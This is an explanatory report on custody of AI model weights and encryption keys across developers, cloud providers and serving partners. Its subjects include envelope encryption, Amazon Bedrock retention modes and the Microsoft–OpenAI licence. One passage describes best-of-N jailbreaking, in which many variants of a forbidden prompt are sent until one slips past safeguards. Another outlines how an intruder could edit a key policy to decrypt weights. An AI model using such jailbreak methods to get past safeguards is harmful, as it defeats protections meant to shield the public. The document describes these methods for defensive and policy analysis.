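# Who Holds the Keys to AI Model Weights: Developers, Cloud Providers and Serving Partners

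## Weights, keys and the parties who can hold them

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Only a machine that holds them in readable form can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models to themselves and sell access over the internet, but they usually store and run those weights on another company's computers, often Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's. Encryption is one way to keep the owner of the computers from reading the weights. It makes data unreadable without a secret number, the key. Key custody is the power to use that key, to authorise others to use it and to withdraw it. Several companies may each hold part of that power over the same model.

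### Weights and what a thief gets

The developer, the company that trains the model and owns the result, sets the values of the weights (also called parameters) by passing large amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjusting them. The largest models of mid-2025 had from hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the developer Anthropic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading closed model, one whose weights are not public, at hundreds of millions of dollars.

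Running a finished model is cheap compared with building one. To rebuild a model, a rival needs the computing power, training data and methods that went into the original, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024). A thief who has the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and thought a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in the memory of AI chips, argues that a competitor could serve a stolen model at negligible marginal cost, and that for many developers the model is the entire product.

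Weights are also easier to secure than the knowledge behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) contrasts know-how, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, with weights, a discrete digital object that a developer can isolate on a few secured servers. A developer can also encrypt weights with a key, which is impossible for what researchers remember.

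A key cannot recall weights that someone else has already copied. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes this point about models whose developers deliberately publish the weights. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a file down, which deters casual users, but a determined person can still get it from anyone who saved it. The developer of a closed model can correct a fault for every user at once, whereas a correction to a published model reaches only the people who install it. Theft would put a closed model in the same position. The thief could also remove its safeguards, and would have none of the developer's legal or commercial reasons for restraint.

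Few such losses are publicly known. RAND knew of one leading model, and arguably a second, that had leaked and could not be recovered, and cited press reports on models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. The two findings are compatible if a leak by someone with legitimate access does not count as theft. That reading matters for custody because every company that receives a working copy gives more people legitimate access.

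### Envelope encryption

Cloud systems normally use two keys to protect model weights rather than one. A data key encrypts the weights, and a wrapping key encrypts the data key. This is called envelope encryption. The wrapping key usually sits in a key management service (KMS), which stores wrapping keys and uses them on request under a written policy.

Take a model with a trillion parameters, each stored as two bytes. The file is 2 trillion bytes long, or 2 terabytes. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, documents a procedure that would protect it in five steps, which AWS's *Generate data keys* describes for data of any kind:

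1. The developer's software asks the KMS for a data key. The KMS generates one of 256 bits, which is 32 bytes, and returns two versions of it: a readable one, and a copy that the KMS has encrypted under the wrapping key.
2. The software encrypts the 2-terabyte file with the readable data key. It does this outside the KMS, which never handles the file.
3. The software erases the readable data key from memory and stores the encrypted copy beside the encrypted weights.
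4. When the time comes to load the model, the software sends the encrypted data key back. The KMS checks the request against its policy, decrypts the 32 bytes with the wrapping key and returns the readable data key.
5. The software decrypts the weights and erases the data key again.

Let *W* be the weights, *d* the data key and *k* the wrapping key. The developer stores *C* = Encrypt(*d*, *W*) and *E* = Encrypt(*k*, *d*). To recover the weights, the KMS computes *d* = Decrypt(*k*, *E*), and the developer's software then computes *W* = Decrypt(*d*, *C*).

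The arrangement works because the file is 62.5 billion times as long as the key that opens it. To change the wrapping key, a developer re-encrypts only the 32-byte data key, not the 2-terabyte file. The same saving applies with several wrapping keys, since, as AWS explains, a customer can encrypt one data key separately under each of them. Two companies could then open the same encrypted file, each through its own KMS. The wrapping key stays inside a hardware security module, a hardened device that performs operations with a key without releasing it in readable form.

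A developer who disables the wrapping key blocks step 4 from then on, but a program that already has the data key in memory, or has already decrypted the weights, can keep using them. If someone has copied the data key, changing the wrapping key doesn't shut them out either, because *d* still decrypts *C*. The developer must encrypt the weights again under a new data key, which works only if nobody kept the old file.

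A KMS also changes what an attacker has to obtain. Instead of knowing the key, the attacker must meet a condition that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe as "having authorization in the KMS API policy". In their example, an intruder takes over a developer's AWS administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage, looks up which key protects them, edits the policy to add himself and uses the KMS to decrypt them. He gets the model even though the key never leaves its hardware. Custody therefore includes the right to edit the policy, and the people with that right belong on any list of those who can read the weights. For especially dangerous models, the guide suggests connecting the KMS only when the serving software has to load the weights.

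### Developers, providers, partners and users

The developer owns the weights. The cloud provider owns and operates the machines that store or run them. A serving partner is a company other than the developer that runs the developer's model for users. One company may fill two of these roles. A cloud provider that offers another company's model through its own service is also the serving partner, and a developer that does work in its own data centres needs no outside provider there.

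Developers and cloud companies make two kinds of deal that look alike from outside, because in both the model runs in the cloud company's buildings. In one, the developer rents machines, storage and perhaps a KMS, and builds its own service. The developer's engineers install the software that loads the weights, decide which programs may request the data key, and can replace or shut down the model. In the other, the developer hands the model to a partner, which runs the service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the second kind "inference-as-a-service" (inference means running a trained model) and give Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI services as examples.

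For custody, the two arrangements differ in whose software requests the data key at step 4. On rented machines, the developer's software does. In a partner-run service, a system that the partner administers requests the key, so some policy must let that system decrypt, and the developer depends on a contract or on technical restrictions inside the partner's system to limit what happens next. On rented machines, even a provider that cannot log in to a customer's virtual machine may have administrative tools that can stop the machine, duplicate it or change its security settings. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that providers restrict their own operators' access to those tools too, and warn that outsiders have difficulty checking whether they have done so.

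Serving a popular model also adds more places where any of this can go wrong. According to *CloakLM*, training tends to run on uniform, tightly controlled clusters, while serving spreads across rented chips, shared data centres and many locations. All those places hold the same long-lived weights file, which stays unchanged over millions of requests.

### Four custody arrangements

Cloud providers offer customers four ways to divide control of a wrapping key, though the names vary by provider.

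| Arrangement | Who generates the wrapping key | Where it sits | Who can use it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed key | The provider | The provider's KMS | The provider's services, on the customer's behalf | The provider |
| Customer-managed key | The provider's KMS, at the customer's request | The provider's KMS | Anyone the customer's policy admits, through the provider's KMS | The customer |
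| Bring your own key (BYOK) | The customer | The provider's KMS, with the original at the customer's | Anyone the customer's policy admits, through the provider's KMS | The customer, who can also delete the imported copy |
| Hold your own key (HYOK) | The customer | A system outside the provider's control | The provider's KMS, by asking that system each time | The customer, by disconnecting the system |

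Provider-managed keys require the least work from the customer. By default, AWS encrypts data with keys that its services own. The customer pays nothing for these keys and cannot see their policies, audit their use or delete them. An older type is kept in the customer's account, where the customer can read the policy and the usage log but change neither. AWS stopped creating keys of this type for new services in 2021. Both types protect the data if someone steals a disk, but neither gives the customer control over what the provider decrypts.

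The customer writes the key policy for a customer-managed key. AWS requires exactly one policy per key and gives nobody permission by default, not even the key's creator. The customer can read the log of each use, disable the key, or schedule it for deletion after a waiting period of 7 to 30 days. AWS's hardware modules still generate and hold the key material, so the customer controls the key by sending instructions to a machine that AWS runs.

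Under bring your own key, the cloud provider still holds a copy of the customer's key that it can use. The customer generates the key on its own equipment, encrypts it for transit and uploads it. According to AWS's *Protecting imported key material*, a hardware module at AWS decrypts the key, re-encrypts it under another key that exists only in the module's volatile memory, and from then on uses it much like a key generated by AWS. AWS says the customer remains responsible for the key "while allowing AWS KMS to use a copy of it". The customer does benefit, because it knows how the key was generated, can set an expiry date, and can delete the imported copy at once instead of waiting a week or more, then upload it again later.

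The provider therefore holds the imported key, and the customer's original is of limited use elsewhere. AWS does not publish the format of the ciphertext its KMS produces with an ordinary symmetric key, the type that wraps data keys, and does not support decrypting it outside KMS. A developer that imported its own key could not use the original to unwrap the data key at another provider. It would have to ask AWS to unwrap the data key first, or keep a separate copy of the weights.

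Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that a provider "essentially has access" to a KMS that it runs, both physically and over the network, and could bypass the policy and use the key to decrypt weights. AWS stresses that keys never leave its certified hardware modules in readable form. Both can be right, because a provider that made its own modules answer an unauthorised request would receive the data key without needing to extract the wrapping key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite no case of a provider doing this, but the first three arrangements give a developer little protection from the provider itself, as opposed to the provider's other customers.

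With hold your own key, the wrapping key stays in an external key manager, which the customer controls and the provider must call each time it wants to unwrap a data key. AWS's *External key stores* states that if the customer disconnects the key manager, AWS loses all access to the wrapping key until the customer restores the connection, although AWS services that briefly keep a data key in memory can go on using that data key until they discard it. The customer has a veto but not sole control, because AWS adds a layer of encryption with its own key material. Neither side can decrypt alone, so a provider that stopped cooperating could lock the customer out.

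In all four arrangements, "customer" means the holder of the cloud account, which may not be the developer. A developer that rents machines is the customer and may choose among the arrangements. When a serving partner runs the model from its own account, the partner is the customer, and the developer may never have controlled the "customer-managed" key. A bank that uses the model through the partner's service might bring its own key for its prompts and stored files, but that key would not protect the weights.

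### Readable weights at run time

The protections described so far apply to weights in storage. To produce an output, the machine multiplies the user's input by the weights through layer after layer, which requires the actual numbers. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature in 2025 for the scale and speed that AI models require. The weights therefore have to be readable somewhere while the model runs. On an ordinary server they are unencrypted in memory and on the links between chips, where, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a sufficiently privileged party can read them: the software that divides the machine among customers, the host's operating system, another customer, or a person with physical access. Control of the wrapping key therefore does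 not determine who can read the running model. Hardware that isolates memory from the machine's operator, combined with the release of keys only to verified software, is meant to prevent this access. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, who ranked such hardware protection fourth in importance among AI security priorities. Several of its authors work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells security services to AI developers.

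How much any arrangement is worth depends on whom the developer or the user wants to keep out. There are five candidates.

- Provider staff may have administrative tools, physical access to the machines, or both. An external key manager lets the developer refuse their requests to open stored weights, but it does not stop someone who can read the memory of a server where the model is already running.
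- Intruders at the provider inherit whatever access they manage to take over. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise designers to assume an attacker who controls every machine, network and storage system outside the isolated hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.
- Governments with legal orders need no break-in. They can direct an order at a company that is able to comply, so the location of the key affects which company, and which country's courts, they have to go through.
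- The serving partner needs working weights to do its job, and encryption that locked it out entirely would end the service. The developer's worry is that the partner might copy the weights, alter the model, or go on running it after the developer wants it to stop.
- The developer itself is a risk from the user's point of view. It might read the user's prompts, change the model or withdraw it. If the developer alone builds the software that handles the prompts, Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out, the user cannot be sure that the software does not reveal them. A wrapping key in the developer's hands gives the user no protection here, and it strengthens the developer's power to cut the user off.

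## Amazon Bedrock: a cloud provider runs other companies' models

Amazon Bedrock is the AWS service through which customers use AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. AWS runs the models itself, so it is both the cloud provider and the serving partner. A developer cannot enter the accounts where its model runs, which assures customers that the developer cannot read their prompts. This arrangement requires the developer to leave a working copy of its weights in accounts it does not control.

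### From the developer to a deployment account

An AWS account holds machines, storage and keys, and has its own rules on who can access them. For Bedrock, AWS keeps a separate "model deployment account" for each developer, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Anthropic's models and OpenAI's are therefore in different accounts. Developers have no access to these accounts, even the ones that hold their own models, and requests to the models stay on AWS's network.

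AWS does not say there who operates the accounts. Anthropic comes close to saying it in *Claude Platform on AWS*, its guide to choosing between two ways of using Claude. The guide lists AWS as the operator of everything that runs Claude on Bedrock, on infrastructure that AWS controls.

The developer gives a finished version of the model to AWS, which installs it in the deployment account and offers it to customers on Bedrock's own release schedule. When a user sends a prompt, AWS checks the user's permissions, runs the model and returns the output. The handover is the least documented step. Neither company explains in these guides how the files reach AWS, which key encrypts them on the way or how many copies AWS makes. When AWS launched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it offered the model from Virginia and Stockholm, which suggests at least one working copy in the United States and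 one in Europe.

Developers accept this because it brings them customers. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, says Bedrock's whole value is that it is a neutral place between companies and developers. He says this is why regulated firms and European organisations use it instead of going straight to the developer.

OpenAI made the same exchange in 2026, after Microsoft's exclusivity ended. On 28 April OpenAI (2026) announced a limited preview on Bedrock of its coding agent Codex and its models, including GPT-5.5, its best at the time. Bedrock processes all customer data from Codex, and eligible customers can count their Codex spending towards their existing AWS spending commitments. Bedrock also carries OpenAI's gpt-oss models, but anyone can download those weights, so AWS's custody of them puts no secret at risk. GPT-5.5 is a closed model, and once it was on Bedrock, AWS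 was running the closed models of two direct competitors.

### The key to the base weights

The base weights are the ones the developer delivered, which all users of the model share. AWS does not say who holds the wrapping key for these weights, whether in its page on the deployment accounts, in *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI*, or in its guides to data retention and abuse detection. Anthropic's guide and OpenAI's announcement do not identify the holder either. The companies may specify the holder in their contracts.

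At least three arrangements would fit what the companies have published.

- AWS could hold the wrapping key inside the deployment account. The developer could not withdraw it and would depend on its contract with AWS.
- The developer could keep the wrapping key in an AWS account of its own, under a policy that lets the deployment account use it. By disabling the key, the developer could stop AWS from loading the weights again. AWS would still operate the KMS that held the key.
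- The developer could keep the wrapping key in an external key manager, out of AWS's hands.

In all three cases, AWS's machines hold readable weights while the model runs, unless Bedrock uses isolated hardware. AWS describes a "zero operator access" design for Bedrock, but it promises this for customers' data and does not mention the developers' weights.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions, for a small group of vetted customers. Three days later, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic asked AWS to revoke all users' access to both, citing a US export-control directive. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and Fable 5 later returned. The request suggests that Anthropic depended on AWS to turn the models off, but Anthropic may still have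 had a key of its own. Even with a key, it would have had reason to ask AWS, because withdrawing the key would not have stopped copies already in memory.

Bedrock does offer encryption keys to its users, and it is easy to mistake these for control over the model. They protect other things.

- Fine-tuning means training a model further on a customer's own examples. AWS makes a private copy for the customer, who can have it encrypted under a customer-managed key. If the customer disables the key, it locks its own copy and nobody else's. The base model keeps running for every other user.
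- A customer can also import a model whose weights it already has. Its key then does protect a full set of weights, but only because the customer has taken the developer's place.
- Logs of prompts and outputs belong to the user, and a key on them keeps other people from reading the user's records. It has no effect on the weights.

Anthropic also supports customer-managed keys on the service it runs itself through AWS. They must be AWS KMS keys in the same region as the customer's workspace, and they too protect the customer's data.

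### What each party can do

The table shows what powers each of the three parties has over a closed model on Bedrock. "Documented" means AWS or the developer states the point. "Inferred" means it follows from how the service works. "Not public" means the answer is not in any of the AWS, Anthropic and OpenAI documents named above or below.

| Power | Amazon | Developer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the base weights | Inferred: its machines must load them. Not public: whether any employee could | Documented: cannot reach the copy in Bedrock. Inferred: keeps its own copy | Inferred: no, receives only outputs |
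| Read prompts and outputs | Documented: in limited cases, such as flagged Fable 5 traffic | Documented: no | Inferred: its own |
| Change the model | Inferred: could replace the files or the software around them. Not public: what its contracts forbid | Inferred: only by delivering a new version to Amazon | Documented: can tune a private copy, not the base model |
| Log use | Documented: keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days for some models | Not public: what usage figures Amazon passes on | Documented: its own activity, through AWS's audit log |
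| Switch off | Documented: can suspend a user's access to one model or to all of Bedrock | Documented: by asking Amazon, as in June 2026. Not public: any means of its own | Documented: can block models that require retention, for its own organisation only |

The developer owns the weights but has the least control of the three parties over the copy in Bedrock. It can still decide whether to supply its next model, and on what terms. Anthropic used that power in 2026 to change how Bedrock handles prompts.

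### Retention settings and the review of misuse

Until June 2026, a Bedrock user could generally expect that no developer would see its prompts. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic required that prompts and outputs be available for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests. Its example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. A filter that checks one request at a time may detect nothing unusual. Espionage and data extortion campaigns can also be spread over many requests. Anthropic's later post, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), adds that some misuse comes from people who have stolen a business customer's credentials.

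AWS implemented the requirement through a setting called the data retention mode. At launch, users who wanted Fable 5 had to choose the "provider_data_share" mode, and AWS warned that their data would then leave AWS's security boundary. Anthropic said on its page that data retained through Bedrock would stay in AWS. Farris thought both statements could be true if the data sat in AWS's storage while Anthropic's reviewers read it there, but neither company had confirmed this in writing. He also complained that AWS had published instructions for turning sharing on before those for blocking it across an organisation. One healthcare user quoted by InfoQ had a contract with AWS that covered patient data and needed to know whether Anthropic would sign one too.

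AWS has since reversed the sharing. The updated version of AWS's *Data retention*, the guide to this setting, describes four main modes, from the strictest to the most permissive:

| Mode | What the user permits |
|---|---|
| none | AWS stores nothing |
| default | AWS follows the model's own policy and may retain data, which the developer does not receive |
| aws_review | AWS may retain data and have its own staff review it |
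| provider_data_share | Formerly, sharing with the developer. AWS now treats it like aws_review |

A user can choose a mode for a single project or for its whole account in a region. The project's mode takes priority, then the account's, then the model's default. Each model has a minimum mode. Fable 5 requires at least `aws_review`, so Bedrock blocks a request from an account set to `none`. Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, can run with `none`, and AWS keeps no data from it even if the account is set to `aws_review` to use Fable 5. An organisation's administrators can also forbid the more permissive modes for the whole organisation, which makes Fable 5 unavailable.

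AWS says that it does not share content with developers "today", and that customers who chose the old mode, provider_data_share, in June do not need to change anything. However, those customers have still given permission for sharing. Switching to aws_review would withdraw that wider permission without affecting their access.

According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS retains all traffic for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, for up to 30 days and runs automated checks on it. AWS staff may read anything flagged by a classifier, a program that sorts requests by risk. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS retains only flagged traffic, also for up to 30 days, and describes only automated checks. For any model, AWS may also store and review images that appear to show child sexual abuse. AWS's older statement that no human has access to inputs and outputs is therefore out of date.

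The change made AWS, which runs the machines, responsible for reviewing misuse. Anthropic can require a review as a condition of supplying the model, and it decides which customers may use Claude models without retention. But on Bedrock it has to rely on AWS's reviewers to notice misuse, and AWS does not state in either guide whether it tells Anthropic what they find. The barrier that reassures users also makes it harder for a developer to learn how people are attacking its model.

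Anthropic's newer programme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, would give customers part of this work. Anthropic announced it on 1 September 2026, after consulting more than 100 customers and its cloud partners, and it entered public beta in November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). The system flags possible misuse, while customers keep the prompts and responses in their own cloud storage and investigate the alerts (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*). On Bedrock, AWS plans to let customers supply both the storage and the encryption key. Eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 there without retention until 31 December 2026. This would protect a customer's records from AWS and Anthropic better than the June terms did, but it would depend on the customer to investigate its own employees honestly. The customer's key would again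 encrypt only prompts and outputs, not weights.

### Services that the developer runs

Customers can also use Claude through AWS without Bedrock. AWS made a second service, Claude Platform on AWS, generally available on 11 May (AWS, 2026). Anthropic operates it and processes prompts outside AWS's security boundary, while AWS handles login, permissions and billing. The model may not run on AWS, because Anthropic says it may route requests to its primary cloud and move parts of the service without notice.

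Anthropic and AWS divide the powers in the table differently on the two services. On its own platform, Anthropic can replace a model, set usage limits and apply its own retention rules without going through AWS. New models are available there on the day Anthropic releases them. AWS could presumably still shut out a customer by refusing the login, but it does not operate the model. Anthropic recommends Bedrock to organisations that need AWS to be the only company processing their data, and to those that need certain US government or health-data approvals.

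Anthropic controls its own platform but may rent the computers that run it. Where it does, it relies on the provider not to break into the machines, whereas on Bedrock it relies on AWS to run the model as agreed.

Claude is also available on Google's and Microsoft's clouds. For each service, Anthropic's *API and data retention* identifies the data processor, the company that handles personal data on the customer's behalf.

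| Service | Who runs the model | Data processor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS (documented) | AWS |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic (documented) | Anthropic |
| Claude on Google Cloud, "Google managed" | Google (inferred from the name) | Google |
| Claude on Google Cloud, "Anthropic managed" | Anthropic (inferred from the name) | Anthropic |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Not public | Anthropic |

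The processor's identity shows who handles the prompts, but not who holds the key to the weights. Anthropic does not address that question for Google or Microsoft in its retention pages. In the Google-managed service, as in Bedrock, the cloud provider sits between the user and the developer. Choosing Microsoft Foundry, however, would not keep a company's prompts from Anthropic, because Anthropic is the processor there.

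Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, its list of models that need extra safeguards, the 30-day retention rule applies by default on every cloud that offers those models. Anthropic added Claude Fable 5.2 to the list on 9 November 2026. On 2 December, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced another kind of hosting, in which customers could run Claude inside their own data centres on equipment that AWS calls AI Factories.

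## Microsoft and OpenAI: a licence that carries a copy of the weights

On Bedrock, AWS keeps a working copy of a developer's model to serve it to customers. Microsoft has broader rights to OpenAI's models. It serves them from its own cloud, Azure, and its licence to OpenAI's intellectual property also lets it build its own products on them through 2032. In 2025 the two companies confirmed that Microsoft's rights extend to the weights.

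### What the licence covers

Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI through three deals, in 2019, 2021 and 2023, and obtained rights to OpenAI's technology in the process. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, explained why Microsoft wanted those rights when he testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the two companies. According to GeekWire, he said Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and wanted to be sure of access to the IP from the partnership.

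The current terms come from an agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft announced on 28 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) and an amendment of 27 April 2026. Under the October agreement, Microsoft's rights to models and products run through 2032. They cover models developed after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails" that the companies did not describe. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, meaning its confidential methods for developing models, end in 2030, or earlier if an independent panel of experts verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI.

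The companies list weights among the things that do not count as research, along with the model's architecture, its fine-tuning code, and the inference code, which loads the weights and produces outputs. Microsoft keeps its rights to everything on the list, presumably until 2032, since the companies gave no separate end date and every item is part of a model or of the systems that run it. However, models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use do count as research, so Microsoft's rights to them, presumably including their weights, end in 2030 at the latest. This exception would matter most if OpenAI kept its strongest models to itself.

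Microsoft has rights to everything it needs to run and alter the model, unlike a thief who has only the weights. If OpenAI stopped cooperating, Microsoft should therefore be able to keep running the models it had already received.

Microsoft announced the April amendment in much shorter form, and OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* gives the same terms.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
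|---|---|---|
| Rights to models and products | Through 2032 | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity | Exclusive until AGI | Non-exclusive |
| Where OpenAI may sell | API products only on Azure until AGI, other products on any cloud | All products on any cloud, normally on Azure first |
| Weights and inference code | Named, and Microsoft keeps its rights | Not mentioned |
| Rights to research | Until 2030 or verified AGI | Not mentioned |
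| Deletion, return, audit or keys | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement that Microsoft's licence was still exclusive and that Azure remained the only cloud for "stateless" APIs. These interfaces let other companies' software send requests to a model, and they treat each request separately, keeping no memory of earlier ones. Both kinds of exclusivity ended two months later, and OpenAI's closed models appeared on Amazon Bedrock the next day. The change let OpenAI give working copies to more companies without taking Microsoft's away. Because the companies amended the October agreement instead of replacing it, its terms on weights probably still stand.

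Microsoft's rights do not amount to control of OpenAI. *Nadella's courtroom defense highlights Microsoft's deep stake in OpenAI* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2026) reports that Nadella told the jury the agreements gave Microsoft broad access to the technology but not operational control of the company. Musk's lawyers disputed the distinction. *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (Piedmont Exedra, 2026) recounts how they drew out that Microsoft had a right to take part in "major decisions" affecting its commercial use of the technology and to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI. In future, Microsoft may place one employee there for every ten of OpenAI's own. Those employees can learn how OpenAI builds its models, which is knowledge that keys cannot protect.

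### Why encryption does little against a licensee

OpenAI could deliver its weights to Microsoft as an encrypted file and keep the wrapping key in its own external key manager. Microsoft would then have to ask OpenAI to unwrap the data key whenever it wanted to load the model. If OpenAI refused, Microsoft could not load the model on new machines unless it already had a copy of the data key. But this arrangement would let OpenAI suspend a right that it had sold to Microsoft through 2032, and would leave Microsoft with the dependency that Nadella wanted to limit.

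OpenAI could instead release the data key only to software it had checked. This works best when the developer decides what the software does. But Microsoft has rights to the inference and fine-tuning code, and it presumably wants to change both to suit its own products and chips. To allow those changes, OpenAI would have to release the key to software that Microsoft had written, and that software could save the readable weights to a disk.

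Encryption protects Microsoft's copy from outsiders. The companies have not disclosed who holds the keys. Under any arrangement, a partner with a right to a usable copy must be able to decrypt it, so OpenAI's protection against Microsoft has to come from the contract and OpenAI's ability to enforce it.

One published term would be hard for OpenAI to verify. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's IP to develop AGI before OpenAI has declared it, Microsoft's models must stay within limits on computing power. The companies set these limits well above the size of the systems that trained leading models in 2025. To check compliance, OpenAI would need to find out how much computing power Microsoft had used for a training run in its own data centres, either by an audit or by taking Microsoft's word. The companies mention no right of audit in their announcements, though the full contract may contain one.

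A court could order Microsoft to stop using a model or to pay damages, but it could not retrieve copies that nobody knew about. Microsoft's financial interest may protect OpenAI better, because a leak would hurt Microsoft too. In October 2025 Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI's for-profit company, a stake worth about $135 billion, and OpenAI had agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. But the two companies' interests are not identical, because the October terms allow Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other companies.

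### When the licence ends

After 2032 Microsoft will need a new agreement to keep using OpenAI's models, unless unpublished terms provide otherwise. Any copy of the weights it still holds will continue to work. Contracts covering confidential material often require the recipient to return or destroy it and certify having done so, and OpenAI and Microsoft may have agreed to something similar. No public term covers deletion or return, and the companies mentioned neither in their public statements of October 2025, February 2026 and April 2026.

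If Microsoft had kept the weights encrypted everywhere outside working memory, it could make them unusable by destroying every copy of the data key. That is easier than finding every copy, including backup copies, of a file that may be terabytes long. OpenAI could inspect storage systems and logs, but it could not prove that no copy remained.

Microsoft may also have models derived from the weights. A fine-tuned model is an altered copy of the original. A smaller model trained on the original's outputs contains none of its weights but may have many of its abilities. The public terms do not make clear whether Microsoft would have to give up either kind.

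Deletion could become an issue before 2032, because Microsoft's rights to internal and research models end by 2030, or sooner if the panel verifies AGI. It will matter most for models that Microsoft receives shortly before its rights expire, since these could still be among OpenAI's best. A model from 2026 will probably have little commercial value by 2032.

### G42: taking the weights to another country

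A licensee with a working copy may want to run it abroad, or with partners the developer did not choose. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates whose chairman is the country's national security adviser. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The following month Smith told Reuters that a second phase of the deal could include exporting model weights (Free Malaysia Today, *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*, 2024). He gave no firm date and did not say whether the weights would be OpenAI's.

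The companies had not settled how to protect the weights. Reuters reported that weights could not then be encrypted while in use, and Smith thought that promising ways of doing so were at least a year off. One alternative was a "vault within a vault", in which Microsoft would physically separate the parts of a data centre that held the AI chips and weights and restrict who could enter them. This would make it harder for G42's staff or an intruder to reach the servers, but it would not stop people whom Microsoft had allowed inside or an attacker who came in over the network.

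Microsoft's contract also required G42 to check who its customers were and to prevent Chinese companies from using Microsoft's technology to train AI. If G42 broke the agreement, Microsoft could impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London rather than the UAE's courts. Microsoft said it could then seize G42's assets in many countries. This might deter G42 from breaking the agreement, but it would not recover weights that had already reached someone else. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House foreign affairs committee, feared the safeguards were too weak to stop Chinese espionage and complained that the government had not fully briefed Congress.

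The United States had no rule restricting the export of AI models at the time, but it did control chips. Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024), which relies on unnamed sources, describes a licence for chips at a UAE site that Microsoft would operate. Microsoft had to keep out people from countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and people on the Commerce Department's list of restricted parties. The conditions also covered people physically in China, who could reach the site only over a network, so the licence seems to have restricted remote access too. It also prohibited training models at the site for people from the embargoed countries.

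These conditions protect weights only indirectly, by controlling who can get near the machines. Axios describes no condition that would still apply to a copy of the weights once it left the building. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule to regulate weights directly, requiring licences to export those of the most powerful closed models. It withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

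By November 2025 Microsoft was using chips in its UAE data centres to provide access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to its own account of its investments there (Microsoft, 2025). If those chips run the models themselves, and not only applications built on them, the weights are readable in the UAE while the models run. Earlier licences had allowed Microsoft to bring in chips equivalent to 21,500 Nvidia A100 processors. In September 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of 60,400 more, under what Microsoft called updated and stringent safeguards.

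Microsoft also described a binding agreement with G42 on physical security, cybersecurity, export controls and checks on customers. The companies call it an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, although it is between two private companies, which consulted both governments. Microsoft did not say whether it had built the vault, or whether G42 could load or decrypt any model. It described the data centres as its own, so it had apparently taken the weights abroad without giving them to another company. That could change if G42 acquired its own chips and copies of the models. Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025) reports that a Microsoft executive predicted the US government might later approve chip exports to G42 itself.

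### Apple and Google's Gemini models

Apple and Google have a comparable arrangement but have published even less about the weights. In January 2026 they announced that Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026). The models would run on Apple devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for handling larger requests without storing users' data or letting Apple read it. The companies did not say whether Google would give Apple Gemini's weights.

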